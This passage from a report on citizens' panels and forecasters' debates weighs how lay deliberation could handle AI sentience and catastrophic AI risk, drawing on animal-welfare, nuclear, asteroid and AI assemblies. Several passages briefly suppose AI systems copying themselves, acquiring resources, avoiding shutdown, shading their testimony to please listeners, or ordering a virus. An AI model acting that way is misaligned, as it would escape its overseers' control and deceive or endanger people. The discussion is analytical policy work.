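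This is good evidence that members weren't just approving a technology scientists had presented to them, and this dialogue eased Birch's fear of expertise laundering. However, the sponsor had also raised the wider question. A 2021 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2022) had recommended that a coherent vision of the future food system should guide innovation in farming, and the discussion guides for the 2022 dialogue mentioned this recommendation. The earlier dialogue had fed into the Council's inquiry, so it may have influenced the recommendation. To find out whether participants would have widened the question without help, organisers would have to leave the recommendation out of the guides for some groups.

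An AI panel could easily widen its question in the same way. If a government asked members about safeguards for possibly sentient chatbots, they might reply that companies shouldn't build such chatbots at all. Organisers ought to record that answer even if it falls outside the remit, because a report that covered only the safeguards would make members appear to accept the activity they wanted to stop.

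### The RSPCA's assembly

In 2025 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a British charity that campaigns on animal welfare, commissioned and paid for an assembly on the subject. It had more at stake than any other sponsor in this section. Forty-four people from England and Wales met for six sessions between May and July, heard 18 expert speakers and produced 15 recommendations on pets, farming and wild animals. Every recommendation had at least 75% support, and most had over 90%. Participedia, an online database of public participation, describes the process in detail.

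According to its report on the project, the RSPCA had already proposed a "new social contract" in which people would see animals as sentient beings instead of commodities. The assembly's agenda came from the charity's own public consultation, although the charity had also tested the ideas in a nationally representative poll. A nine-member advisory group with experts on farming, law and animal welfare helped to choose the topics. After the assembly finished, the RSPCA decided which recommendations to adopt in its campaigns.

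Recruitment was weak. The organisers sent 15,600 letters offering £300, but fewer than the expected 1% of recipients replied. They then emailed people on a database who had taken part in such events before or shown an interest in them, which brought the pool to 336. Over half of the pool probably came from the database. The first selection used only people who had replied to the letters, but some later replacements came from the database. The organisers balanced the group on attitudes to animals, which helps, though a dairy farmer might still have hesitated to accept an invitation from the RSPCA.

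The charity overstated the result in public. It headed one announcement *The people of the UK have spoken*, although nobody from Scotland or Northern Ireland was eligible for the assembly. An RSPCA policy director told the veterinary news site MRCVSonline that "the voice of the public is now clear" and urged the government to act on its promises.

None of this proves that the RSPCA captured the assembly. Cruelty to animals is unpopular, and any representative group would probably have supported stronger protection. Some of the ideas don't look like a charity's standard demands, such as the plan that Farming News describes for calling up members of the public to restore local habitats. But several of the assembly's priorities matched existing RSPCA campaigns, and because all the members heard the same speakers, we can't tell from the near-unanimous votes whether they reached those priorities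 independently. A second assembly with a joint briefing from the RSPCA and a farmers' union would be a much better test. If over 90% of its members also voted for similar changes to farming, the RSPCA's role in the first assembly would be much less of a concern.

Speakers discussed the moral and legal status of animals, but the assembly was asked to recommend policies and started from the premise that animals have interests. Exercises encouraged members to imagine an animal's point of view, but nobody acted as a representative or guardian for animals. Afterwards, the organisers asked members whether they had felt heard and informed, but didn't test what they had learnt. Members rated their likelihood of changing their behaviour at 6.9 out of 10, and the RSPCA said some had already started eating fewer animal products. The rating shows that the event affected members, but without a comparison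 group or an earlier measurement, it can't show by how much.

### Comparing these beings with AI systems

Birch uses one framework for fetuses, embryos, animals and AI because in each case people must decide how to treat something that might be able to suffer before anyone can be sure whether it does. The panels' results support part of that approach. Irish members agreed on a law without agreeing on what a fetus is, and the embryo groups agreed on principles despite incompatible religious beliefs. These results make it more plausible that people could agree on AI policies while disagreeing about consciousness, as Bales and Gabriel suggest.

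The closest parallel to AI is the embryo dialogue's discussion of stem cell-based embryo models, which scientists make without sperm or egg to resemble real embryos. Some participants thought the models had the same moral status as embryos, some thought they deserved less respect, and others compared them to a hair sample. One group wanted a legal limit so that scientists couldn't say of a model that "it doesn't matter that it's twitching and saying ouch". An AI panel would probably disagree in similar ways about a machine that imitates a person.

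However, those who thought the models were equivalent to embryos argued from their human origin, which AI systems lack. Birch observes that people are usually less confident that an animal is sentient the more distantly it is related to humans. Almost everyone accepts that cats and dogs feel, but some people doubt that birds do, whose ancestors separated from those of mammals at least 170 million years ago. Kinship gives a panel a starting point, because a related animal may have a brain structure like one that matters for sentience in humans. A language model isn't related to humans at all. Its fluent conversation may make it seem closer to us than a fish does, but Birch points out that a computer emulation of an animal's brain could be sentient without being impressively intelligent. Such an emulation might be unable to converse with a panel.

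Participants discussing embryos also had visible biological markers to refer to. Many of them liked the 14-day limit because it coincides with the appearance of the primitive streak, and they looked for a similar marker at 28 days. Regulators could measure an AI system's size or the computing power used to train it, but neither is an accepted sign that the system can feel.

A chatbot, unlike an embryo or a pig, could address the panel itself, but its testimony would be very hard to interpret, so this would not clearly solve the problem of representation that the RSPCA's assembly left open. Companies train chatbots partly to give answers that people like, so a chatbot could describe suffering to a sympathetic member and deny it to a sceptical one. Its developer could also train it to deny suffering to everybody. Because of the gaming problem, Birch would presumably discount most of what a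 chatbot could say on its own behalf. Using AI to help summarise the discussions, as the RSPCA's facilitators did, would create another problem, because a system similar to those under discussion would help to write the panel's record.

Companies also control much of the evidence about AI. The developer often decides who may examine a system's internal workings and what to publish about its training. Birch would look for signs of sentience in those internal workings, because a system's behaviour is so easy to game. A panel's experts might therefore need permission from the company whose product they are assessing. Outsiders can inspect openly released models, but these may differ from the ones a panel has been asked about. In the UK, by contrast, a regulator licenses embryo research. Participants in the 2023 dialogue could question the regulator's representatives as well as scientists, though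 they still worried about what commercial funding might do. A panel on AI would benefit if transparency rules like those in Birch's licensing scheme were in force before it met.

Finally, companies can copy an AI system at will. Human embryos for research are scarce because they come from donors, and some participants thought donors should have a say in how long scientists could study them. Participants saw the almost unlimited supply of embryo models as one of the models' main advantages. If the models could suffer, that supply would be a reason for alarm, and a company can start new copies of a chatbot far faster than a laboratory can grow cells. A panel that found the risk to one system tolerable would have to ask whether it would tolerate the same risk for a million copies. The rules that worked for embryos wouldn't transfer easily either. A 14-day limit keeps each embryo from reaching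 a later stage, but it is unclear what a time limit would protect if a company could pause a system, copy it and restart it the next day.

Neural organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, share some features of both cases. They are human in origin, but they can't speak and can be produced in large numbers. Birch would treat an organoid as a sentience candidate if it developed a working brainstem that produced sleep-wake cycles. In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* announced a stakeholder group, rather than a lay panel, to write guidance on this research. A lay panel on organoids would be useful practice for one on AI, because members would have to consider a possible mind with no face or voice, without persuasion from a chatbot.

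## Panels on extreme risks, and forecasters' debates on AI

A panel on catastrophic risk from AI would have to judge a harm that may be very unlikely, that nobody has experienced and that could kill a large part of humanity. The closest older subjects that lay panels have considered are nuclear waste, nuclear reactors and asteroid impacts. To reach a verdict on any of these, members have to judge how likely the harm is, how much risk to accept, and whether to believe the people supplying the figures. It matters which of these judgments decided the verdict, because members have good reason to defer to experts only on how likely the harm is.

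### A jury that doubted the business case

In 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia store other countries' nuclear waste, projecting revenue of A$257 billion against costs of A$145 billion over about 120 years. According to World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, the state government then asked a jury of 50 people which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss, held over 200 public sessions, and convened a second, much larger jury. That jury had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the "opportunity" to take the waste.

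More than 300 people served on the second jury, which met over three weekends in October and November, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). Although the scheme had been described as an opportunity, two-thirds of the jurors didn't want to pursue it "under any circumstances". The other third would have gone ahead on certain conditions.

World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* gives the jury's main reasons for rejecting the proposal. Jurors thought they had too little information to vote yes, had no confidence in the economic case, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented. They also worried about safety, but the three main reasons don't depend on a leak being likely. Consent is an evaluative question about who may impose a risk on whom, and the economic objection is mostly about trust.

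The distrust was understandable, because no country was selling permanent storage for foreign waste on this scale. The commission's consultants therefore had no market price to work from, and small changes in an assumed price make a large difference to the total over 120 years. But a juror who disliked nuclear power from the start could also have criticised the economics because it was the easiest part to attack. A second set of projections from an unconnected team would have helped to distinguish the two kinds of juror, since those who objected only to the evidence should have become more favourable if the second team had found similar profits.

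Jurors also treated their lack of information as a reason to refuse, which made sense because refusing kept things as they were. A panel on AI with the same attitude would lean towards refusing if a government asked whether to permit a new kind of system, but it might also lean against banning an equally dangerous kind that companies already sell.

World Nuclear News, a trade publication, complained that the "randomly" selected jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. Almost every mini-public has this problem, and it is probably worse on a subject with organised opponents. The premier, Jay Weatherill, at first said the debate was not over, but his government dropped the plan the following year.

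### South Korea's reactor poll

President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. Two new reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already 28.8% complete. Jang (2017), in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*, reports that about $1.4 billion had already been spent and that cancelling would lose an estimated $2.3 billion in total. Moon suspended construction and promised to follow the result of a deliberative poll. In *Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily column, Fishkin defended consulting the public, arguing that the choice raised questions of value and that technocrats shouldn't simply apply their own values.

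Kim, Lee and Lim (2018), in *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process*, explain how the organisers tried to make the process fair. People with energy expertise or a direct stake couldn't sit on the committee in charge, and the nuclear industry and its opponents could each reject candidates. Three representatives from each side then negotiated the rules, questionnaires, briefing and choice of speakers. These meetings were private and bad-tempered, but they made it harder for either side to call the result rigged.

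According to Participedia, the committee surveyed 20,000 people by telephone and drew 500 from those willing to take part, balancing them by gender, age and opinion on the reactors. The 500 had 15 days before the forum to read a 70-page sourcebook and could also watch 11 online lectures. In October, 471 of them spent three days listening to both sides, talking in groups of nine or ten and sending questions to the experts. The committee surveyed opinions four times, from the first telephone call to the end of the forum.

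Participants' average knowledge score rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then 6.0 over three successive tests, Kim, Lee and Lim report. In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to cancel them. On longer-term policy, 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to maintain it and 9.7% wanted to expand it, according to Aju Daily. Moon let construction resume and said there would be no more new reactors.

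A majority wanted both to build two reactors and to reduce nuclear power, a combination that a simple vote for or against nuclear power would not have shown. The two positions are consistent, though Jang calls the combination ironic. Cancelling the two reactors would have wasted money already spent on them, a loss that doesn't arise with reactors not yet begun. South Korea also had 24 reactors running already, so two more added only part of the total risk. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that participants saw finishing the reactors as the practical choice because the country couldn't switch to renewable energy at once.

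### What the Korean participants were judging

Participants rated safety their most important concern, at 6.7 on a seven-point scale, ahead of a stable energy supply and the environment, both at about 6.3. These ratings don't measure how likely they thought an accident was. A participant could give safety the top score and still vote to build because she believed the engineers, or because she thought the risk was real but smaller than the danger of power shortages.

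Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, compared surveys from the start and end of the forum. Participants rated most considerations about as important after the three days as before. Those who cared more about the cost and stability of the electricity supply tended to vote for building, and those who cared more about safety and the environment tended to vote against. But the number of undecided people fell from about 130 to about 13. On this evidence, the forum mainly helped people work out which option suited the values they already held, which is close to what Birch wants a panel to do. However, the paper is short and gives few figures, and the researchers work at a graduate school for the nuclear industry.

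Of the 471 participants, 275 voted to resume and 196 to stop, a margin of 79. More than 79 participants made up their minds at the forum, and the result would have reversed if 40 of the winning side had voted the other way. The quality of the arguments over those three days could therefore have decided the fate of the reactors, but so could some less creditable influence.

Kim and Yim (2018), who are nuclear engineers, conclude in *Compensation to Local Residents* that participants were unduly influenced by what they had heard last. In the last survey, participants could write down what the government should do next, and their answers mentioned local residents, companies and land 189 times. The briefing and earlier debates had scarcely discussed compensating residents or helping them to move, but in a speech just before the survey, a campaigner against the reactors had described people near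 another plant who had been asking for years to be relocated.

The speech may well have prompted some of these answers. But only 90 of the 189 mentions were about compensating residents, and another 35 were about local companies and industry. Participants could also have thought of the residents on their own when considering each decision's consequences. And the side that gave the speech lost the vote, so any effect on the main question was too weak to change the result.

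Other studies linked opinions to different parts of the process. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* found that the small-group discussions were especially strongly associated with switching sides. The experts' debates seemed to favour building the reactors, and the television debates stopping them. None of these studies is an experiment, since everyone could attend every part, and people who were already changing their minds may have found the discussions more useful. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning deepened political divisions over the reactors.

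Trust also seems to have mattered. In *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), participants who thought the process was fairer changed their opinions more, and those who found the information reliable were more likely to think the process fair. Feeling fairly treated may make people more open to persuasion, or people who have just changed their minds may prefer to believe the process was fair.

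The organisers gave a random half of the participants the sourcebook's chapters for and against in reverse order, and a panel of experts checked the numbers. Nobody checked the non-numerical arguments, though each side could attach footnotes to the other's text. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that it had objected to 19 claims in the opponents' chapter, of which the opponents changed two and accepted footnotes on five. It considered the other 12 false. The society was not neutral, but its complaint points to a problem for deliberation on AI, because many of the most important claims about catastrophe contain no number to check. Fact-checkers could not settle, for example, whether a very capable system would try to avoid being switched off.

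Residents near the plants had the most at stake but no vote. Kim, Lee and Lim report that the organisers excluded them from the participants, although some spoke on panels. This kept out interested parties, but it left people who lived at a safe distance to decide what risk was acceptable for those who didn't. The South Australian jury treated the lack of Aboriginal consent as a reason to refuse. This problem is smaller for a panel on AI than for one on a reactor, because an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, unless the panel is drawn from one country and the danger extends to every country.

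### The same technology in Japan

Japan held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that support for generating no nuclear power by 2030 rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received background materials, and to 46.7% after the forum. Most of the increase came before the discussion. Matsui (2020) compares this poll with the Korean one, in which opinion moved towards completing the reactors.

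The two groups could have reached different conclusions without either being wrong. The Japanese group was asked about a national target 18 years ahead, and its members had just lived through a nuclear disaster in their own country. The South Korean group was asked about two half-built reactors. Any claim about what informed citizens think of nuclear power therefore needs to specify when they were asked and about what. A panel on AI that met a month after a serious incident would probably reach a stricter verdict than one that met a month before, even if experts learned nothing new from the incident.

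### Asteroids, where the odds are not in dispute

In November 2014 nearly 200 people attended day-long citizens' forums in Phoenix and Boston about NASA's plans for asteroids. ECAST, a network of universities and science museums, ran the forums with NASA's support. Participants discussed how to search for dangerous asteroids, how to defend the Earth from them, and which version of a mission to retrieve asteroid material NASA should choose. David Tomblin and colleagues describe the forums in *Integrating Public Deliberation into Engineering Systems* (2017).

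Astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact by counting craters and asteroids. An object about 140 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, hits the Earth roughly once every 20,000 years, and one a kilometre wide roughly once every half a million years. Panel members can accept such figures and go straight to questions of value, such as how much to spend on telescopes. They would also have to consider whether countries can be trusted with the technology, since a country that can push an asteroid off course could, in principle, push it towards another country. Using a nuclear explosive to deflect the asteroid makes this worry more serious.

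More observation also settles whether any particular asteroid will hit the Earth. In February 2025 NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 rose to 3.1%, and within a week new measurements had brought it below 0.01%. Experts on AI have no comparable way to measure the risk and no past catastrophes to count, and they disagree about which other events, if any, are similar enough to learn from.

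### Forecasters who argued for months

Enough careful argument might bring the estimates for AI closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tried this twice with people much better prepared than a lay panel. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports on a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events over the short term.

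The experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams for each group, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they looked at another team's reasoning. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. It couldn't score forecasts about 2100, so it also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
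|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of discussion, the experts still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger and colleagues were surprised at how little either group persuaded the other. One possible explanation was that participants had too many subjects to cover and did not examine this one thoroughly.

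The institute therefore ran a smaller project in 2023 that dealt only with AI, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The institute paid 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, to spend eight weeks reading, debating and trying to find out why they disagreed. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times as high.

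Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. So most of the disagreement wasn't about the next few years. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in something unprecedented, and expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous by default, so the burden of proof was on the sceptics.

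The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their dispute about 2100 was therefore about timing.

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. Overall, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe somewhat less seriously, since those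 estimates partly depend on how fast AI improves. But forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress may still be right that people will keep control of AI, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about extinction.

### Why a lay panel might agree when forecasters can't

The 22 people in the smaller project were there because they disagreed, and some had defended their positions for years. Lay people who have never thought about AI catastrophe are less committed to a position, so a panel might well converge where the forecasters didn't. Its agreement would still be weak evidence about the probability of catastrophe. If eight weeks of argument between well-informed people couldn't reconcile estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the evidence that would settle the question probably doesn't exist yet, and a panel can't discover it in a few weekends.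 If the members all ended up near 5%, the most likely reason would be something in the briefing, such as the median from a survey of AI researchers, or a feeling that the truth must lie in the middle.

A panel that ended divided would arguably have understood the subject better than one that agreed. Organisers could test this by asking members to give a probability range instead of a single number, and to say what would move them to the top or bottom of it. A member who answers "somewhere between one in a thousand and one in five, depending on whether people would notice in time" has learnt more than one who answers "5%".

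### Choosing a policy when the odds are disputed

Supporters of panels can reply that members don't need to settle the probability, because some precautions make sense whether it is high or low. This is correct for some precautions and not for others. Take an imaginary country of 50 million people, all of whom would die in an AI catastrophe, and two proposals for this century. A testing scheme would cost £1 billion and cut the risk by a twentieth. A moratorium would cost £1 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk. The expected number of lives saved is

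population × probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed.

| Proposal | If the risk is 0.12% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Testing scheme | 3,000 lives, at £330,000 each | 500,000 lives, at £2,000 each |
| Moratorium | 30,000 lives, at £33 million each | 5 million lives, at £200,000 each |

British officials value preventing one death at very roughly £2 million when they make decisions about areas such as road safety. By that standard, the testing scheme is well worth its cost on both the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates of the risk, so the panel can recommend it without deciding who is right. The moratorium is well worth its cost if the risk is 20%, but far too expensive if it is 0.12%. It breaks even at 2%, which lies between those two estimates, so a vote on the moratorium is partly a vote on how likely the risk is.

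Even the testing scheme would not be worthwhile on Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk, which is below 0.01%, because the scheme breaks even at 0.02%. But a panel can use such a calculation to see roughly how sceptical someone must be to oppose a precaution, which is easier to discuss than an exact probability.

The table also leaves out two disputes. People who agree about the danger may disagree about how much a policy would reduce it. If rival countries ignored the moratorium, it might remove only 1% of the risk instead of half. Each expected life saved would then cost £10 million even if the risk were 20%, and someone very worried about AI could reasonably vote against the moratorium. The forecasters' debates can't settle this because they were mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen, not what would prevent it.

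The other dispute is about values. The calculation counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A panel that counted the loss as 17 times greater to include those generations would find the moratorium worthwhile even on the sceptics' estimate. How much future people matter is a good question for lay members, but the wording of the briefing could have an enormous effect on their answers, because a speaker could ask them to imagine any number of future people.

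Forecasters have estimated how much precautions would reduce some risks. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if companies that sell synthetic DNA were also required to screen their orders and customers, and the most capable models were restricted and protected against misuse.

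DNA screening is probably the best example of a precaution that a divided panel could support. A member who thinks an AI takeover is nonsense can vote for it to guard against terrorists, and a member who fears a takeover can vote for it because a hostile system might try to order a virus. Bales and Gabriel hope for similar agreement on policy among people who disagree about consciousness. The experts' figures were forecasts too and could be badly wrong, but screening is cheap enough to be worth having even if it works much less well than they expect.

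For an expensive measure such as the moratorium, organisers could ask members how high the risk would have to be before they supported it. Members could answer without knowing the odds, but they would need to consider what a ban would cost, whom it would hurt and how much they owe to future generations. The South Australian jury's experience suggests that they would also want to know who had estimated those costs. If the panel settled on a threshold of 3%, for example, the government would have to compare it with experts' estimates, and it could justify either decision by choosing whether to ask the sceptics or the concerned. To prevent this, the panel could decide in advance what should happen when the experts' estimates fall on both sides of its threshold, as they do now.

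## Deliberations and surveys on AI

Since 2023, organisers in more than ten countries have asked cross-sections of the public to deliberate about AI, mostly about how people should use it. Surveys have asked more directly whether AI systems could have experiences and how dangerous they might be. Survey respondents get no briefing, so their answers show roughly what panel members would think before deliberating.

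### What people think before a briefing

When Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and US adults in May 2024, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. For 2034, the medians rose to 25% and 30%. A panel recruited at the time would have started out very doubtful about existing AI systems but fairly open-minded about those of the next decade.

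*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the 2024 wave of the AIMS survey, which has tracked American opinion on AI and sentience since 2021. Of 1,099 adults in a nationally representative sample, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. A representative panel of 40 would include about seven people who said yes, 18 who said no and 15 who were unsure. Opinions may well have changed since, because only 29% of the sample had ever had a conversation with a robot or an AI system.

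People may accept that an AI system might feel something without thinking that anyone owes it much. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were confident that a system had subjective experience. Strong majorities said that it should behave honestly and be accountable for its actions. Fewer said that it deserved protection, and support was lowest for things like voting rights, citizenship and access to energy. Respondents were far less keen to protect such systems than to protect animals or the environment, and their support was closer to that for protecting businesses. Organisers of a deliberation who introduced AI welfare as a new kind of animal welfare would therefore start from a comparison that much of the public doesn't accept.

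Public surveys about AI catastrophe mostly measure worry. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, taken before an assembly in November 2025. Of these residents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. More worried about hacking and other malicious uses (81%) and about deepfakes and disinformation (77%), and slightly fewer about job losses (59%). When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 68% picked data protection and about 40% preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

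Fear of losing control of AI is common, at least among the residents who answered, a tenth of those invited. But someone who is "extremely concerned" might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%, and the answers don't show how much they would give up to reduce it. A panel on acceptable risk would have to work out that trade-off almost from scratch.

### How far the answers depend on the question

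Dreksler and colleagues tested one change of wording. They asked some respondents how likely AI systems were to have subjective experience by a given year, and others in which year the likelihood would reach a given level. The two versions produced similar forecasts. This is mildly reassuring, but all respondents read the same definition of subjective experience, so the test doesn't show whether a different definition would have changed the forecasts.

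In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. In the AIMS survey, conducted about six months later, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A government could reach opposite conclusions about what Americans want depending on which survey it cited.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted people without a firm view. Pauketat and colleagues excluded those who answered "no opinion". Excluding everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed from the other survey raises support for a ban from 31% to 43%, still far below 66%. The samples also differed, and "sentient AI" may remind people of robots in films in a way that "subjective experience" doesn't. To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to randomly assign each version to half of one sample. Until someone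 does, a panel's organisers should use the same wording before and after deliberation, and avoid describing any starting level of support as what the public thinks.

Survey results also depend on where researchers recruit respondents. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to another 1,510 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, using its "representative sample" option. In this sample, 57% supported the ban, and answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific users had much more experience of AI, but showed less moral concern for it and saw less risk from it. Characteristics such as age, income and politics didn't reliably explain the differences.

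This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a briefing cheaply, because much research on digital minds relies on Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message might persuade Prolific users but fail with the wider public. Neither survey gave people arguments about AI sentience and then asked them again, so neither shows how much a briefing would change opinions on moral status.

### The Swiss assembly

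The Swiss assembly followed the standard method fairly closely. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who answered the survey, 177 volunteered for the assembly, or 2.5% of those invited. The organisers chose 40 members by weighted draw, balancing age, sex, education and politics. They knew the volunteers' views on AI from the survey, but don't list those views among the traits they balanced.

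The members met for four days over two weekends. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing in the field. Two national parliamentarians, one from the Centre and one from the Greens, then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics. The members identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five and spent the second weekend writing proposals. Facilitators edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone, so it was hard to change the members' meaning unnoticed.

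The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label to certify human-made work, stronger copyright, a task force against cybercrime and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. It also proposed more money for sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

None of the proposals deals with uncontrollable AI, even though 63% of survey respondents had been very concerned about it and the members were free to choose the issues. Perhaps the members thought that Switzerland could do little about it alone, or that other problems were more urgent. But catastrophic risk was not among the topics listed for the speakers, so members who were worried about it had little new information. An open agenda may therefore not be enough to get a difficult subject discussed if no speaker covers it.

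The members came closest to this report's two questions in the preamble to their proposals. They called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, and urged people to "avoid humanizing AI". That appeal could affect how people think about moral status, since someone who follows it will probably dismiss a chatbot's claims to have feelings. But the members offered it as advice about human relationships, and the listed topics didn't include whether AI systems could be conscious. It would be a mistake to cite the appeal as an informed verdict that AI systems can't be conscious.

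Some of the proposals would need much more work before a government could use them. A minister could set up a federal AI office fairly easily, but taxing providers for lasting job losses would require a tax rate and a way to prove that a particular product had caused the losses. A panel on catastrophic risk would have the same difficulty, because a regulator could not enforce a recommendation such as "Keep AI under control". A regulator could enforce a limit on what a system may do before its developer must stop, but such a limit is much harder to write in four days.

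### Who gained from the Swiss briefing

In a final questionnaire, 39 members rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 on average for neutrality. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. If the organisers compared each member's two answers, the average shift in a group of this size would have to be about a third of a standard deviation to reach significance, so the change was probably not trivial. There was no comparison group. Members may have learnt that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have come to see AI more favourably because they had spent four pleasant days at an AI centre.

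One proposal called for lasting public funding for AI research. Its examples of what the money could support included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. EPFL had also hosted the assembly and supplied its main speaker, who talked about open models and Swiss initiatives.

The recommendation to fund universities looks like capture, but people who already trusted universities could easily have made it without any encouragement. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. An assembly hosted by a body that does no AI research would help to show whether the host influenced the recommendation. The Swiss case is still a warning that sponsors other than companies can have something to gain.

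### A county's own use of AI

Snohomish County, Washington, asked its residents the much narrower question of how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes the assembly, in which 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026. Together they put in more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 each. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as how AI could make county services more efficient.

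Members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with what New America calls strong consensus. So more than 15 proposals failed, which suggests that the members were more selective than members of the French climate convention, who rejected only one measure out of 150. These numbers don't show why the proposals failed, and some may just have overlapped with better ones.

The question suited an assembly well. The county can change its own practices without anyone else's permission, officials can later check whether a new rule has reduced errors or delays, and residents know what it is like to deal with the county. None of this is true of questions about extinction or AI sentience. The assembly is good evidence that lay people can work through a long list of practical AI policies, but only weak evidence about how they would handle a question on which experts disagree and nobody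 gets feedback.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's existing AI act. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, so the participants weren't discussing the kind of system that has caused most of the debate about sentience.

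### The Meta forums

The largest deliberations on AI are the community forums that Stanford University has run with Meta. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), the 2023 forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the principles that should guide chatbots. They considered 38 proposals and discussed, among other things, whether chatbots should be able to form romantic relationships with users. That question is related to AI minds, but a person can answer it by considering only the user's welfare.

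Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* covers the next forum, held in October 2024 with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The forum used the usual deliberative poll format, with a control group of about 1,000 people.

Participants wanted to stay in control. They preferred agents that remember a user's past behaviour only if the user actively chooses it, and agents that ask for clarification before producing an answer. They were more willing to let agents help with personal relationships if the other person knew about it. Because participants rated proposals that were already written in detail, a product team could act on these preferences almost immediately. But this method also lets whoever writes the proposals decide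 what is up for discussion.

Deliberation also changed some general opinions about AI. In several countries, participants became much more positive about its benefits. Fewer thought proactive agents are intrusive, and more thought agents help people be creative. They also lost some confidence that AI would make people less lonely. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

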